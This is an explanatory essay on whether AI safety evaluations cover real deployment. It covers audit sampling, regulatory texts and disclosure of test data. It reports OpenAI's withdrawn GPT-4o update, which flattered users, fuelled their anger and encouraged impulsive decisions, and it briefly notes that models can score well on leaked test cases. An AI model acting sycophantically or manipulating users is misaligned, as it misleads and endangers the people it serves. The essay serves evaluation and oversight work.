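Suppose the company receives 14 complaints after a million conversations. The assistant may have given dangerous advice in 1.4 percent of the conversations, with users reporting one failure in 1,000, or in 0.14 percent, with users reporting one in 100. The first rate exceeds the company's limit and the second is well within it, but both would produce 14 complaints. More conversations would not show which rate is correct, because the share of failures that users report would still be unknown.

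The company can remove this unknown by auditing a random sample of conversations. It chooses them before anyone knows how they turned out, finds out what was wrong with each patient, and has doctors with no stake in the result judge the advice. If it audits 2,000 independent conversations and finds at most 12 failures, it can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent would pass this audit about 79 percent of the time.

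Some patients will not reply, and the ones who received the worst advice may be in hospital or dead. If 200 of the 2,000 are missing, there could be anywhere from zero to 200 failures among them. The company should pick some of the missing patients at random and trace them more thoroughly, for example through medical records that users agreed to share when they signed up. It can then use the results to estimate the failure rate among the other missing patients.

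Complaints can still reveal new kinds of failure. One report of a missed infection after chemotherapy cannot establish a failure rate, but it may reveal a stratum the company had overlooked.

Like complaints, legal duties to report incidents depend on someone connecting the harm to the assistant. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, a developer has 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's health. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so no deadline applies if nobody connects a death to the assistant's advice.

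### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it reinforced their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

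OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes generally good results for the model before release on the company's standard evaluations, including those of behavior. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company had discussed the risk. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to users' positive reactions.

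Covering more tasks or users would not have been enough to prevent this. The A/B test involved real users asking their own questions in the actual product, but it measured whether they liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals, so an A/B test that relied on similar ratings was a poor check on the effects of that training.

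The update also combined several changes, including to memory and to how the model learned from feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Testing each change to the symptom-advice assistant separately could miss a similar interaction.

OpenAI monitored the release for two days, changed the system prompt on Sunday night and started restoring the old version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

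The quick withdrawal is encouraging, but sycophancy is easy to notice in a conversation. A dangerous answer about a heart attack can look sensible until someone learns the diagnosis, so two days of monitoring would probably not have revealed a rise in such answers.

### Events that reopen the claim

OpenAI also said that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. A safety claim can therefore become outdated even if the model stays the same.

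| Event | What the company should recheck |
|---|---|
| A new model version or further training | All strata, starting with those that failed most often |
| New instructions, filters or response times | A random sample of old cases through the new product |
| New tools, memory or voice input | Tasks that use the feature, and long conversations |
| A new country, language or group of users | The strata those users add, and any linking assumption about them |
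| A shift in traffic | The overall failure rate, using the new weights |
| A serious incident or near miss | The stratum in which it happened, and similar ones |
| Evidence against a linking assumption | Every stratum that depends on it |
| A fault in the test, or test cases that leaked into training | Every result that used those cases |

A shift in traffic can change the verdict. If long conversations grew from 25 to 35 percent of use and short English questions shrank from 60 to 50 percent, the low end of the company's estimate would rise from 1.4 to 1.6 percent. The company should recalculate every month and reopen the claim as soon as any weight leaves the range it wrote down before launch.

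Kalkar and colleagues want a new review for every updated version, which would take a lot of work for products that change often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and the company had thought the April update was subtle. A less demanding approach is to define in advance which events lead to a brief check and which to a full evaluation, as a safety framework on the website of METR (2025) does. The brief check should include the strata with the most serious failures, and a bad result should lead to the full evaluation.

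The company can sometimes withdraw a claim without withdrawing the product. If it finds a fault in its Portuguese test cases, it can withdraw that part of the claim and switch off Portuguese while it tests again. If an audit shows that the failure rate is above the limit, the company should restore an earlier version that met the limit or close the app. It should keep such a version ready to run and decide before launch who can order the change.

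### Who requires proof of coverage

Few official texts ask developers to show that their tests cover the deployment. Most are about whether the testers are competent.

| Text | Who it covers | What it asks for | Proof of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, if they sign | Evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | In part |
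| California SB 813 | Organizations that want state recognition as AI verifiers | Expertise, independence and documented methods | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Annual audits of catastrophic risk by competent, financially independent auditors, from 2028 | No |

The EU Code comes closest. It defines external validity as calibrating an evaluation so that its results can serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Developers may demonstrate this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how diverse it is. A scope statement would fit this description well. But these items are only examples of acceptable evidence, and the definition leaves out what share of use a test covers and what to do about the rest. A developer could therefore describe the differences carefully without calculating what they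 imply.

The Code also requires developers to draw out a model's abilities in a way that matches both potential attackers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). This is a narrow requirement about coverage, and signing the Code is optional. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026, with a further year for older models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

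Kalkar and colleagues report that California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, sets up a system for recognizing verifiers but does not require any developer to hire one, while Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. An auditor could meet the Illinois law's requirements for competence and independence and still test a model under conditions unlike those in which people use it.

Scope matters more under Connecticut's pilot program, enacted in May 2026, because companies that pass verification can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If a patient sued the symptom-advice company over advice given in Spanish, a verification that covered only English should not help the company's defense, but the court would need the scope statement to know that Spanish was not covered.

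Official guidance on AI testing, including NIST's, is voluntary. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, deals mainly with automated tests of what models can do. It does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests, which is when they decide which users and tasks to include.

None of the three texts in the table would require the symptom-advice company to prove anything, because the company neither develops frontier models nor verifies other companies' products. But a customer such as a hospital can refuse to buy the assistant until the company supplies results for patients like the hospital's own.

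### Public or private data

Outsiders can judge coverage only if they can see enough of the evidence, and forensic scientists have argued for years about how much is enough. When NIST published a draft of its DNA review, several laboratories offered to show the review team their validation studies in private, as they already did for their accrediting bodies. Butler and colleagues declined, explaining that a private review would only replace "trust the laboratory" with "trust the NIST authors who have looked at the laboratory data".

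They also had a practical reason to want the data in public. Nobody can use a summary graph to pick out the known samples most like the one in a case. Similarly, a hospital with many long AI conversations can apply its own weights only if the company publishes its failures by stratum. With just the overall 0.6 percent, the hospital has to accept a mix of cases that doesn't match any hospital's patients. Outsiders with access to the cases can also find faulty questions and wrong answers that the testers missed.

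Companies have several reasons for secrecy, some better than others. Competitors can learn from detailed results how a product works, and attackers can learn how to get around its safeguards. Both are accepted reasons under the EU Code. Developers need to publish only summaries, with sensitive material removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The EU's AI Office can still ask for detailed descriptions of the evaluations. The symptom-advice company also has to protect its patients' privacy. Forensic researchers have a similar problem with genetic profiles, and some have used anonymous samples or obtained consent to share the data.

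AI developers have another reason to keep test cases private, one that forensic laboratories mostly lack. Once test cases are public, they can end up in training data, and later models may do well on them without being any safer. Kaur therefore wants independent bodies to keep some test cases under controlled access. PCAST advises releasing proficiency test problems once the test is over, which suggests a compromise for ordinary cases. The company could publish a fifth of its cases each year and replace them, though it would have to pay doctors for the new ones.

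None of these reasons justifies hiding the scope table. It lists only the strata, their shares of use, and the numbers of cases and failures, so publishing it reveals no prompts, patient records or details of the safeguards. A company that considers its traffic shares commercially sensitive can publish rounded figures. If the company finds the table embarrassing, readers have a reason to ask for it.

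Kalkar and colleagues propose different levels of access for material that has to stay private. An oversight body would see the full report, customers would see the parts that concern their own use, and the public would get a statement of the scope, result and limitations. NIST's objection still applies, because the public would have to trust the oversight body. This improves on trusting the company only if the body can publish findings the company dislikes.

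Outside evaluators often lack that freedom. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes terms that let evaluators publish freely about a model after its release but required approval to publish what they had learned from earlier access. OpenAI made the final decision about which parts of their findings appeared in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access similar to employees' access, but Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication have already begun.
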